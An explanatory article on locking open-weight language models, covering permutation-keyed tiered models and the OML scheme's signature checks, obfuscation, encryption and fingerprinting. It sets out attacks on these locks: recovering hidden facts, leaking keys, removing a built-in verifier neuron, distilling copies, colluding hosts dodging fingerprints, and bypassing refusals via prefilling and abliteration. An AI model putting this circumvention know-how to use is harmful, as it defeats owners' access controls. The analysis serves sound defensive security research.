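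For the third test, the team invented 400 people and gave each an age, profession, hobby and salary. They trained the 180-million-parameter model on every biography, with its four statements in all 24 possible orders. They then gave the model three statements from a biography and asked it to complete the fourth. It recalled all 400 biographies with the key and none without it.

A model can also have several levels of access. One 180-million-parameter model was trained with three keys, each of which moved a different 5% of the weights. The first key unlocked German, adding the second also unlocked Turkish, and adding the third also unlocked Spanish. The model kept its earlier languages as it learned the later ones, and its loss on public text varied by less than 0.005. An owner could use this for graded clearance, where each level includes everything below it.

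### What it costs

Pretraining the two main models involved running every piece of text through both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubled the computation. In further tests with 180 million parameters, the team ran the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps. This added about 5% to the computation, and the keyed model was almost as good as with the keyed arrangement run at every step. After private training on Spanish, the difference nearly disappeared.

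The public model also learns slightly more slowly than an ordinary one, needing about 6% more steps to reach the same loss at 180 million parameters. If the 5% and 6% increases apply together, an owner would need about 11% more computation to match an ordinary model (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11). The team haven't shown whether this holds for much larger models. A key that moves more weights leaves more room for private abilities but makes pretraining slightly less effective.

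Authorised users also need to receive the key, which is very small because it contains only positions. The team estimate that with the best possible compression it would be 5.85 KiB for the smaller model and 12.7 KiB for the larger. A LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well as the smaller model would be 3 MiB, about 560 times as large. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the estimates are 266 KiB for the key and 1.9 GiB for the adapter. A key that stored the values of 5% of the weights, as ADALOC's does, would be about 10 GB for a model that size.

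### Three attacks

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on the model that had learned the 400 biographies. In each, the attacker had all the weights but not the key.

In the first, the attacker knows half of the biographies and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them to try to recover the rest. The team compared three starting points: an ordinary model, a tiered model before private training, and a tiered model that had memorised all 400 biographies. All three learned the 200 biographies in the training set within a few passes. None recalled any of the other 200, even after 100 passes, so starting from the model that had memorised them gave the attacker no advantage.

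In the second attack, part of the key has leaked. The team applied random portions of it, from 5% upwards, with 100 selections at each size. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key's swaps, then rose steeply.

In the third attack, the attacker looks for signs of which heads and neurons the key moves. After private training, the neurons in the key tended to have smaller weights than the others. A program that was given the number of heads and neurons to find, and picked those with the smallest weights, achieved an F1 score of about 54%, which here means that about 54% of its picks were correct. In the model with three keys, the best version of this attack scored 41%.

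An attacker may be able to find the moved neurons much more reliably by comparing two versions of the model, although this doesn't show where they go. Private training leaves every weight outside S unchanged. If an owner publishes a model both before and after private training, or updates its private knowledge and publishes it again, an attacker can subtract one file from the other. Nearly every weight that differs belongs to S. To hide S, the owner would have to alter the other weights too, or avoid publishing both versions.

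### Locking facts and locking skills

The first attack looks like the one that broke password-locked models, but the two tests measure different things. El Feghali and colleagues contrast the results. A few good answers restored most of a password-locked model's ability, while 200 biographies restored nothing here.

One invented biography contains no information about another. Knowing that Alice is a doctor who earns $83,472 doesn't help an attacker work out Ben's salary, so the attacker has to recover it from the weights. Any correct answer about the other 200 people would therefore clearly show that the lock had let information through. Solutions to mathematics problems, however, share methods. The password-locked models had also learned one general habit, and training on any good answer weakened it.

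A skill is also easier to obtain elsewhere. Someone without the key could teach the tiered model Spanish by training the public arrangement on Spanish text from the internet. When the team trained an ordinary 180-million-parameter model and the tiered model on the same Spanish text, the ordinary model finished with about the same loss as the tiered model with its key, which suggests that this would work well. Spanish training for the larger model took about ten hours on eight H100 GPUs, and instruction training took about an hour and a half. The team used public datasets that an attacker could also download.

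To test whether the lock protects a skill, researchers could train the public arrangement on a small amount of Spanish and see how quickly it learns. If a model with hidden Spanish learned much faster than one without it, the hidden weights would be helping the attacker. The three starting points from the biography test would make a good comparison, but the team didn't run this test on Spanish or instruction following.

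Results from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something, are similarly hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used nearly the same attack. They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. One set was the years of major twentieth-century events, which a model normally learns in pretraining. For facts of this kind, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with all three unlearning methods.

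The result was different for invented people's birthdays, which the models had learned later through fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the attack recovered less than 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts can make a method look more robust than it is. The 400 biographies also consist of invented facts that a model learned after pretraining, so the same warning may apply.

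Another of their experiments supports the tiered model. Deeb and Roger built a model that still contained a set of invented birthdays but hid them. Its accuracy on these birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The attack can therefore uncover invented facts that a model is only suppressing, but it uncovered none in the tiered model. The likely reason is that the public arrangement puts the neurons the facts depend on in the wrong layers, so there is no suppression for fine-tuning to undo.

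That explanation doesn't guarantee that a different attack would fail. Deeb and Roger point out that information may remain in the weights even when retraining doesn't reveal it. Some newer unlearning methods also do well on this kind of test. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model forgot facts about five topics, and 1,000 steps of retraining on two of them brought back only 9 of 60 answers about the other three. Unlike unlearning, however, a tiered model keeps the facts available to people with the key.

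Deeb and Roger also say that their test doesn't cover skills such as coding, because researchers can't easily divide a skill into independent pieces. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can teach a model the knowledge that a test is meant to detect, even if the model never had it. A successful attack on a skill might therefore show only that the skill is easy to learn.

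The abilities an owner would most want to restrict often combine both. Advanced virology, the team's example, includes unpublished results that an attacker couldn't guess and laboratory reasoning that a model could partly learn from textbooks. The evidence that the lock works is much better for the unpublished results. For the reasoning, the lock is useful only if the attacker lacks good training material or can't afford the training.

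### Searching for the arrangement

An attacker could also look for the key itself. A key of 5.85 KiB contains about 48,000 bits, so there are up to 2^48,000 possible keys. That is too many to guess at random, but so were the possible orderings of TransLinkGuard's shuffled columns, and attackers restored those one column at a time.

The number of keys also overstates how much the attacker has to find out. Swapping A and B in the small network changes nothing, and neither does swapping neurons within a layer of a real model. An attacker who moves a neuron to the right layer doesn't need to put it in the right position there, so very many different keys produce exactly the same model.

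One of the team's released models has 67 million parameters and 16 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Each neuron could belong in the layer where it now sits or in any of the other 15. An attacker who could test neurons one at a time would need 49,152 × 15 = 737,280 trials to check them all, which is quite feasible for such a small model. The attack would also have to handle the attention heads, but there are only 192 of those.

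Whether this would work depends on what the attacker can measure. The partial-key test is encouraging for owners, because accuracy on the biographies gave almost no sign that a guess was getting closer. But accuracy is a crude measure, because the probability of the right answer might rise a thousandfold and still be too low for the model to choose it. The network's internal values may also change with every swap.

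The attacker doesn't need private data to test a guess either. The keyed arrangement was also pretrained to predict ordinary English, so the right set of swaps should give good predictions on public text, and most wrong sets should give poor ones. But the public arrangement also predicts English well, so a search that starts there might have to pass through many bad arrangements before it reaches the keyed one. Researchers could test this by comparing how much a few correct swaps and the same number of wrong ones damage the model's predictions of English. El Feghali and colleagues report no such comparison.

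Training may provide another clue. The weights in S are trained only in the keyed arrangement, so a neuron that the file places in layer 3 may have been trained entirely for layer 9. It might resemble the other neurons in layer 9, or respond more sensibly to that layer's inputs. An attacker could then guess where it belongs without testing every possibility.

The closest earlier design shows why a mathematical proof of difficulty may not help much. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained image classifiers that performed a second, secret task when a key rearranged their weights. They imagined an industrial spy smuggling a company's model out inside a harmless one. They proved that deciding whether any rearrangement of a network's weights performs a given task well enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

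Yet a problem that is very hard in its worst cases can still have good approximate solutions in the cases that matter, and a simple method worked well on the networks Guo and colleagues tried. They took a classifier trained only on CIFAR-100, with no secret inside it, and rearranged its weights to match those of a separate CIFAR-10 classifier as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.35% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.

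This method alone would not steal anything from a tiered model, since the attacker must already have a network that performs the secret task. It also moves single weights freely, while a tiered model's key moves whole neurons and heads, so there are far fewer ways to build one model out of another. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on a proof about the general problem. El Feghali and colleagues don't claim a proof of security, and they list structured searches and analysis of internal values among the attacks they haven't tried.

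### When the key leaks

Even if nobody can work out the key, it could easily be passed on, because it is static and, at a few KiB, small enough to email. McGill-NLP published the key to its 67-million-parameter model beside the weights for research, and the model's page, *TLM-70M*, gives one command that applies it. Applying the key a second time restores the public model exactly.

As with ADALOC, a user can apply the key once and save an ordinary model that needs no credential. A leaked key keeps working in every copy already downloaded. A new key with different swaps would require pretraining the model again, because the network learns to work in one keyed arrangement.

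The owner could give each customer a copy with the neurons in a different order within each layer. The model would work the same way, but each copy would need its own list of positions as a key, so one customer's key wouldn't fit another's copy. If a key leaked, the owner could tell whose it was. But this would only inconvenience an attacker, because anyone with two copies could match the neurons by comparing the weights.

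El Feghali and colleagues say that real use would require careful key management, as well as tests against stronger attacks and on larger models with more realistic abilities. In larger models, the two arrangements may interfere with each other differently or leak information in new ways. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or an attack. The team have made both easier by releasing a series of models of about 20 million to 650 million parameters. McGill-NLP also describes an ordinary counterpart to the 67-million-parameter model, with the same structure and amount of training but no key, which gives outside researchers a baseline.

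## OML: permission checks built into freely distributed models

Unlike a Tiered Language Model, which has one reusable key, an OML model needs a separate token for each input. The check should also be so integral to the model's computation that removing it destroys the model. Such a lock would resist both forgery and removal without special hardware, unlike any lock described so far.

Cheng and colleagues set out the idea in their 2024 paper and in a later revision, *Reclaiming "Open AI"*. They compare an OML file to a compiled program, which people can run on their own machines without seeing how it works. This is less open than publishing the weights. Users control when and where the model runs, and the owner can't alter copies that users already have, but users need the owner's approval to fine-tune the model.

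Six of the twelve authors list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation. An earlier version of the appendix names the Sentient platform as the one that issues the tokens and tracks each paid use, while the revised version calls it "the auditing platform". The group therefore has a commercial interest, so its claim that one version of the scheme is ready to deploy deserves close scrutiny.

### A signature verifier made of neurons

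The signature check beside the image classifier was a separate program, so an attacker could delete it. An owner might try to prevent this by making the verifier part of the network. The verifier can be built in because a neural network can carry out any calculation that a digital circuit can, a fact that Goldwasser and colleagues use in their construction. A signature verifier performs a fixed series of operations on bits, and a circuit can do them all with a few kinds of logic gate.

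Each gate needs only a neuron or two. Let ReLU(z) be the common activation function that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

NOT a = 1 − a,

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1),

a XOR b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

The last gate returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Enough of these gates, connected in the right order, form a network that reads a message and a signature and returns v = 1 if the signature is valid and v = 0 if it isn't. One more neuron can use v to hide the model's answer. If the answer y always lies between 0 and 10, the neuron calculates

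output = ReLU(y − 10(1 − v)).

With y = 7 and a valid signature, the output is 7. With an invalid signature, it is ReLU(−3), which is 0.

This network is as hard to fool as the signature scheme, provided it first rounds each input to 0 or 1. Without rounding, an attacker could submit other numbers. The AND gate above, for example, also returns 1 for the inputs 2 and 0.

A verifier built from neurons is still easy to remove, because the model depends on it for only one number, v. An attacker who finds the neuron that carries v can replace it with the constant 1, and the rest of the verifier then has no effect. To find it, they can buy a few tokens and compare runs with and without them. Most of the model's internal values change with the input, but v is 1 in every authorised run and 0 in every other. The gates' small whole-number weights would probably also stand out among trained weights.

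Cheng and colleagues therefore want the model's useful calculations to depend on the permission check in so many places that no small edit can remove the dependence. They prove theorems about how far any such design could succeed.

### Copying the model from its answers

A model with a perfectly entangled check must still give authorised users good answers, and an attacker can learn from those answers. Cheng and colleagues use this to prove their result about attackers with unlimited queries and computing power. If the model has a limited number of possible inputs, the attacker buys a token for each one and records the answers in a table. A model that takes 16 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant has 65,536 possible inputs, so a table with that many rows replaces it completely and needs no tokens.

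A language model has too many possible prompts for the attacker to record every answer in a table, so the attacker uses distillation, which trains a copy on the model's answers. The copy's average error falls towards zero as the attacker collects more answers to randomly chosen prompts.

Another of the theorems estimates how many answers this attacker needs. The attack succeeds if the number of answers, N, satisfies

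N ≥ C(D + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here ε is the average error the attacker will accept, and δ is the chance that the attack fails because of an unlucky sample. D is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many independent values the attacker's family of models can fit and generally grows with the number of weights. C is an unspecified constant.

For example, suppose C is 1, D is 1,000 and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, so that log(1/δ) is about 4.6.

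| Permitted error, ε | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25,115 |
| 0.1 | 100,461 |
| 0.05 | 401,842 |

Each time the attacker halves the permitted error, ε, they need four times as many answers. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million adds less than 1% to the number of answers. For models whose answers are simply right or wrong, the number of answers grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error only about doubles it.

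An owner who wants to stop this attack must issue fewer answers than the formula gives, but that isn't sufficient, because the theorem applies to an attacker who knows only the family of models and the recorded answers. A real attacker also has the locked weights, and perhaps the public model that the owner started from. Chen and colleagues counterfeited passports for image classifiers and recovered most of the stolen weights' accuracy with 1,000 labelled pictures. An attacker may also want to copy only one of the model's abilities.

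The formula gives very large limits for large models, which could easily mislead an owner. If D were about seven billion for a model with seven billion weights, the limit at ε = 0.1 would be around 700 billion answers (again with C = 1). An owner could sell only ten million answers, far below that limit, and someone might still distil a useful copy from them. The limit also applies to the combined total when customers share their answers, so rationing each customer separately doesn't help if many of them cooperate.

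### What ideal obfuscation would provide

The remaining theorem concerns attackers with realistic resources and relies on **indistinguishability obfuscation**. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. The indistinguishability version is defined more precisely. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, such as one that calculates x(x + 1) and another that calculates x² + x, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of the two an obfuscated version came from.

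Cheng and colleagues apply this to the deletable wrapper. When the token is invalid, their version returns Noise, a useless output such as a fixed answer. The owner obfuscates the whole program before publishing it. Obfuscation doesn't change what the program does, so forging a token still requires forging a signature, as it did with the image classifier's check.

Noise has to be useless for every input, but a fixed label from a ten-label classifier will sometimes be right by chance. The function h also has to give different values for different inputs. If h extracts features from the input instead of hashing all of it, as the general definition allows, a single token would work for every input with the same features. The image classifier had this problem with its signed corner patch.

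The argument that attackers can't remove the check is less complete. Cheng and colleagues compare the wrapper with a second program that gives the same outputs but has the verifier and the model tangled together. After obfuscation, attackers can't tell the two programs apart, so a tool that removes the check from one must also work on the other. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a contradiction because the second program is tangled, but it is one only if nobody can remove the check from the tangled program, which they assume without proving.

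The definition does support the weaker conclusion that the obfuscated wrapper resists removal of the permission check if any program of the same size with the same outputs does. An owner with this kind of obfuscation wouldn't have to work out the best way to entangle the check, because the result would be at least as good. It is still unknown whether even the best way is enough to protect a model, and it can't be enough for one simple enough to copy from a modest number of answers.

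Cryptographers have designed indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions they consider well founded, and the paper cites a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. But Cheng and colleagues say it has severe problems of scale and performance, and they present it as evidence that a secure scheme could exist, not as a practical way to build one.

### Hiding the check in ordinary code

The methods that people can use today give up either the proof or the speed. Ordinary software obfuscation has no proof. Cheng and colleagues suggest the following steps:

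1. Write the signature check as many small conditions, and place them in calculations that the model can't do without, such as those that combine information from different words.
2. Arrange these conditions so that an invalid token steers the model towards poor answers.
3. Shuffle the order of the model's parts, add code that does nothing, and disguise the constants that the verifier uses.
4. Compile the result into machine code and obfuscate it again.

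An attacker can analyse such a program statically, by studying the code without running it, or dynamically, by running it and watching its memory. Most of these steps make static analysis harder. The attacker has an advantage in dynamic analysis, because they can see what the program does when the check succeeds in every authorised run. They can look for values that are the same in all authorised runs and different in all others, as they would to find the neuron that carries v. The search takes longer if there are hundreds of such values instead of one, but the attacker can automate most of it.

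Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any obfuscation eventually, and see the method as a deterrent to less determined attackers. They also note that some disguises in source code disappear when a compiler optimises the program. The paper's main text describes the extra computation as almost nothing, which conflicts with a table listing a slowdown that grows with the amount of obfuscation. The table seems more plausible if the owner adds enough obfuscation to hinder attackers.

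Compiling the model also takes away much of what people want from open weights. Users can't read the parameters, examine how the model works or adapt it with standard tools.

### Computing with encrypted weights

**Homomorphic encryption** lets someone without the key calculate with encrypted numbers. The key holder then decrypts the result and gets the same answer as if the calculation had used the original numbers.

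A toy version for single digits, with 1,001 as the secret key, shows how this can work. To encrypt 2, the owner adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001, for example 2 + 10 + 5,005 = 5,017. Similarly, 3 might become 3 + 20 + 7,007 = 7,030. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

| Calculation on encrypted numbers | Result | Remainder | Decrypted answer |
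|---|---|---|---|
| 5,017 + 7,030 | 12,047 | 35 | 5 |
| 5,017 × 7,030 | 35,269,510 | 276 | 6 |

Both answers are right, and the person who did the arithmetic needed neither the key nor the original digits. But the random part grows with every multiplication. The encrypted digits had remainders of 12 and 23, and their product has a remainder of 276. Multiplying by 5,017 once more would bring this to 3,312, which is more than 1,001, so the remainder would become 309. The owner would then read 9 instead of 2, the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2. Real schemes have to refresh their encrypted numbers before this happens, an operation called bootstrapping that accounts for much of the computation.

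For OML, the owner encrypts every weight and publishes the encrypted model. A user encrypts an input with the owner's public key, runs the model and gets an encrypted answer. The user then sends the answer to the owner with a valid token, and the owner decrypts it. The file contains no permission check that a user could delete, and the weights are never readable on the user's machine. An attacker would have to break the encryption, which is as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem.

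However, the weights and the answers are encrypted with the same key, so a customer with a valid token could send the owner encrypted weights to decrypt and claim that they are an answer. If an answer contains 32,000 numbers, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary, about 219,000 such requests would reveal all the weights of a model with seven billion parameters. The owner can prevent this by demanding a proof that the encrypted answer came from running the model on the authorised input. Cheng and colleagues list such a proof as optional, but the scheme doesn't seem safe without it.

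The owner also sees every answer in this design, and in one variant every input. A hospital would gain no privacy for its records unless the owner encrypted and decrypted inside an enclave.

Speed is the greatest obstacle to using homomorphic encryption. Cheng and colleagues say that it often multiplies the computation required by 1,000 to 100,000. A language model that normally takes 0.02 seconds to produce a token would then take between 20 seconds and 33 minutes. They don't support this range with measurements of their own, and better software and purpose-built chips may since have reduced it. Even a tenfold improvement would leave a model needing at least 100 times the usual computation, which few customers would accept. The most exact versions of the encryption also work only with whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights and may lose some accuracy.

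### Protecting only part of the model

Cheng and colleagues also propose a mixture that they call Melange. The owner protects a small part of the model with an enclave or homomorphic encryption and obfuscates the rest. An attacker who sees through the obfuscation still has to rebuild the protected part from its answers, at a cost of

price per query × number of queries + computation for training.

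If an attacker needs a million answers at one cent each to rebuild the part, the attack costs $10,000 plus the cost of training. The owner chooses the part and sets the price per answer, so Cheng and colleagues describe this as a provable minimum cost, however skilled the attacker is.

That claim is too strong. Their theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for an attack to succeed, but an attack may succeed with fewer. Someone who has removed the obfuscation can also record the numbers that pass in and out of the protected part, perhaps thousands for each query, and these are much more informative than a final answer. Zhou and colleagues' attack on partially shielded models needed hardly any such data, because it rebuilt the hidden arrangement from a public model. The attacker's cost then depends little on the price per query.

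The table compares the constructions, including the fingerprinting scheme OML 1.0. The privacy column shows whether users can keep their data private from the owner or platform without extra protection.

| Construction | Security depends on | Extra computation | Private for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Attackers failing to understand the code | Negligible, by the paper's main estimate | Yes |
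| Enclave | The hardware and its maker | Moderate | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | A mathematical assumption | Very high | No |
| Melange | The protection of each part | Depends on the protected part | No |
| OML 1.0 | The threat of a financial penalty | Low | No |

### OML 1.0: catching misuse afterwards

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, does not stop unauthorised users from running the model. The owner distributes weights that work at full quality for anyone, then tries to detect unpaid use by hosts, the companies that run the model as a service for their own customers.

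Detection relies on fingerprints, which are secret pairs of a prompt and a response. To make one, the team had a language model write a paragraph beginning with a random word, kept the first 16 tokens as the prompt, and chose another random word as the response. For example, the prompt might be the opening of a story about a harbour, and the response might be "pencil". They fine-tuned the model to give these responses while preserving its other abilities. Any other model is unlikely to continue the harbour story with "pencil", so a service that does is probably using the fingerprinted model.

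The scheme then works as follows:

1. The host signs a licence and deposits money as collateral.
2. Each time a customer sends a query, the host asks the platform for a signed permission, and the platform counts the use.
3. People called provers pose as customers and occasionally send the host a fingerprint prompt.
4. If the host's service gives the secret response, the platform checks whether the host requested a permission for that query.
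5. If there was no request, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses the collateral.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish cryptographic keys, such as a signing key, from "AI-native" keys, which are something the model has learned. OML 1.0 uses both. The signed permission is a receipt that protects an honest host from a false accusation, and it is as hard to forge as any digital signature. The fingerprint shows which model produced an answer, and its reliability depends on training.

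The general definition of an OML model also allows learned keys. It requires bad answers only when a token is far enough from every valid one, so a token close to a valid one may also work. This would be a serious weakness in access control, as it was for passports and passwords. It matters less for fingerprints, because the host never has to present one and doesn't know what they are.

### How likely a cheating host is to be caught

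Suppose a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries, and provers send it n fingerprint prompts at random times. Each prompt has a probability of 1 − α of falling among the reported queries, where it reveals nothing. The probability that all n prompts miss is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

If the host hides 10% of its queries, 50 prompts all miss with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it hides only 1%, the same 50 prompts all miss about 60% of the time, and the provers need around 527 to reduce that to 0.5%. With 1,024 fingerprints, they can catch any host that hides more than about 1.4% of its queries, with less than one chance in a million of missing it. With 8,192, the figure is about 0.2%. (An appendix of the paper prints the formula the wrong way round, but its examples agree with this version.)

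The penalty has to outweigh what the host saves by cheating. A host that owes $100,000 in fees and hides 10% of its use saves $10,000. The platform has about a 99.5% chance of catching it after 50 prompts, so collateral slightly above $10,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the host hides 1% instead, it saves $1,000, but the chance of catching it with 50 prompts falls to 39.5%, so the collateral would have to be more than about $2,500.

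These calculations assume that the host can't guess which queries come from provers. If it could, it would report those queries and hide others, so the team write most prompts in ordinary English. The calculations also assume that each prompt works only once, because the host sees it and can block it afterwards. A model licensed for a long period therefore needs a large supply of prompts.

More fundamentally, the threat works only against hosts who have signed a licence and paid a deposit, and a thief has done neither. A fingerprint may help the owner in court if the thief runs a public service, as an ordinary watermark would, but no prover can send a prompt to a model that the thief uses privately. OML 1.0 doesn't prevent removal or forgery as the two games define them, because anyone with the weights has a model that works without a token.

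### How many fingerprints a model can hold

The team tested the method on Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They report that the model could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. Training 1,024 fingerprints into it took about an hour on four modest GPUs.

A host may fine-tune the model for its own customers, which can accidentally erase fingerprints. To measure this, the team fine-tuned fingerprinted models for three passes through Alpaca, the instruction dataset also used on the tiered model.

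| Fingerprints added | Still working afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

If the owner adds more fingerprints, more survive, but the gains shrink quickly. Doubling the number from 4,096 to 8,192 adds only 122 surviving fingerprints. Losing fingerprints also weakens each test, because the provers don't know which ones still work. If 70% do, a test of 50 prompts has about a 2.7% chance of missing a host that hides 10% of its queries, compared with 0.5% if all the fingerprints work. The provers would need about 73 prompts to get back to 0.5%.

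*UTF* (2024) describes a fingerprint that may last longer, made from undertrained tokens, which rarely appear in a model's training data. Fine-tuning data seldom contain these tokens either, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change the model's response to them. The fingerprint still worked after Llama-2-7B-chat had been fine-tuned on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. But a host can easily recognise and block a prompt made of such tokens, so this method seems better suited to identifying a model whose host isn't expecting a test.

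None of the fine-tuning in these experiments was intended to remove fingerprints. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses Alpaca, training Llama-3.1-8B on it to measure whether fingerprints survive. A host who wanted to remove fingerprints could train for longer, choose data for that purpose or distil the model into a new one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that distillation might remove the fingerprints while keeping the model's performance, and that no mature defence against this exists for language models.

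Even a system prompt can interfere with fingerprints. The team tested ten system prompts that the model had not seen in training, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The table shows the average share of 1,024 fingerprints that still worked, and the model's score on a set of standard benchmarks. In the rows marked "Yes", the team had trained the fingerprints with various other system prompts.

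| Model | Trained with system prompts | Fingerprints working | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No | 61.9% | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 98.7% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B, with more protection against forgetting | Yes | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 47.1% | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 98.1% | 0.60 |

Instructions that continued after the user's text disabled the most fingerprints. When one such instruction told the model to respond only if the query was about food, just 4% of the Instruct model's fingerprints worked without the extra training, compared with 96% with it. The extra training didn't reduce the Instruct model's accuracy, but the base model lost five to nine points, which is too large a drop to describe as keeping nearly its original accuracy.

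All ten test prompts leave the customer's words intact. A host could instead have a small model paraphrase every query before passing it on. This would break up the 16 tokens that each fingerprint depends on and probably disable many fingerprints, but it would also somewhat reduce quality and speed.

### Hosts that compare their copies

Each licensed copy can have its own fingerprints, which lets the platform tell which host is cheating but also lets hosts work together to avoid detection. Two hosts can send every query to both of their copies and refuse to answer if the responses differ. An ordinary question gets similar answers from both copies, but a fingerprint gets its secret response from only one. A larger group can return whichever answer most of its copies give. These attacks multiply the computation needed for every answer several times, so they make sense only if the licence fees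 are high.

Cheng and colleagues counter this by giving the same fingerprint to many copies. Suppose at most two hosts are working together:

1. The owner divides all the copies into three groups and makes three fingerprints. Each one goes into every copy except those in one group.
2. Two copies can belong to at most two groups, so at least one group contains neither of them.
3. Both copies contain the fingerprint that this group lacks. They agree on the secret response, and the service gives it.
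4. The platform now knows that the cheating copies are outside that group. It repeats the process with the remaining copies until it has found them.

For N copies and up to K cooperating hosts, this takes about K(K + 1) log₂ N fingerprints if the owner can choose each new division after seeing the last result. With 1,000 copies, that is about 60 for two hosts and 1,100 for ten. But the owner must add all the fingerprints before releasing the model, so cannot choose divisions based on earlier results. Cheng and colleagues prove that random divisions still work, but the number of fingerprints needed grows roughly with the fourth power of K. With ten cooperating hosts, the owner would therefore need far more than the 1,000 or so fingerprints that the model could hold without losing accuracy.

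Hosts could also use a less predictable rule when their copies disagree, such as choosing an answer at random. The paper's defence against arbitrary rules gives separate fingerprints to every possible set of K copies. With 1,000 copies and two hosts, there are 499,500 such sets, and each needs several fingerprints. The authors accept that this is impractical and leave a better method to future work.

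### Dishonest provers and platforms

A prover might secretly work for the host and warn it about fingerprint prompts. The platform can limit the damage by giving each prover a different set of prompts, so that one honest prover with enough of them can still catch the host. A prover might also try to frame an honest host by inventing a response. To prevent this, the platform keeps the correct responses secret from provers, so one who has never queried the model would have to guess the right word.

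The platform could cheat by claiming that an ordinary answer from an unrelated model was a fingerprint. A cryptographic hash can prevent this by fixing the relationship between prompts and responses in advance, as in a method called Chain & Hash. Hosts and their customers still have to trust the platform with their data, because in the full description of the protocol the host sends each query to the platform to get a permission. This removes the privacy that local use was supposed to provide. Sending only a cryptographic commitment to the query would avoid this, and in the paper's shorter description of the scheme, the platform logs commitments.

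Cheng and colleagues say that OML 1.0 lacks loyalty, one of the three properties in OML's name. A loyal model refuses to work without permission, which they regard as essential for safety. A fine can compensate an owner for unpaid use, but it can't undo the harm from a dangerous answer. They suggest adding loyalty by training the model to keep its refusals when someone fine-tunes it. Research on such training has continued since then, but the tests of open-weight safeguards showed that prefilling and abliteration can get around these refusals without any fine-tuning.
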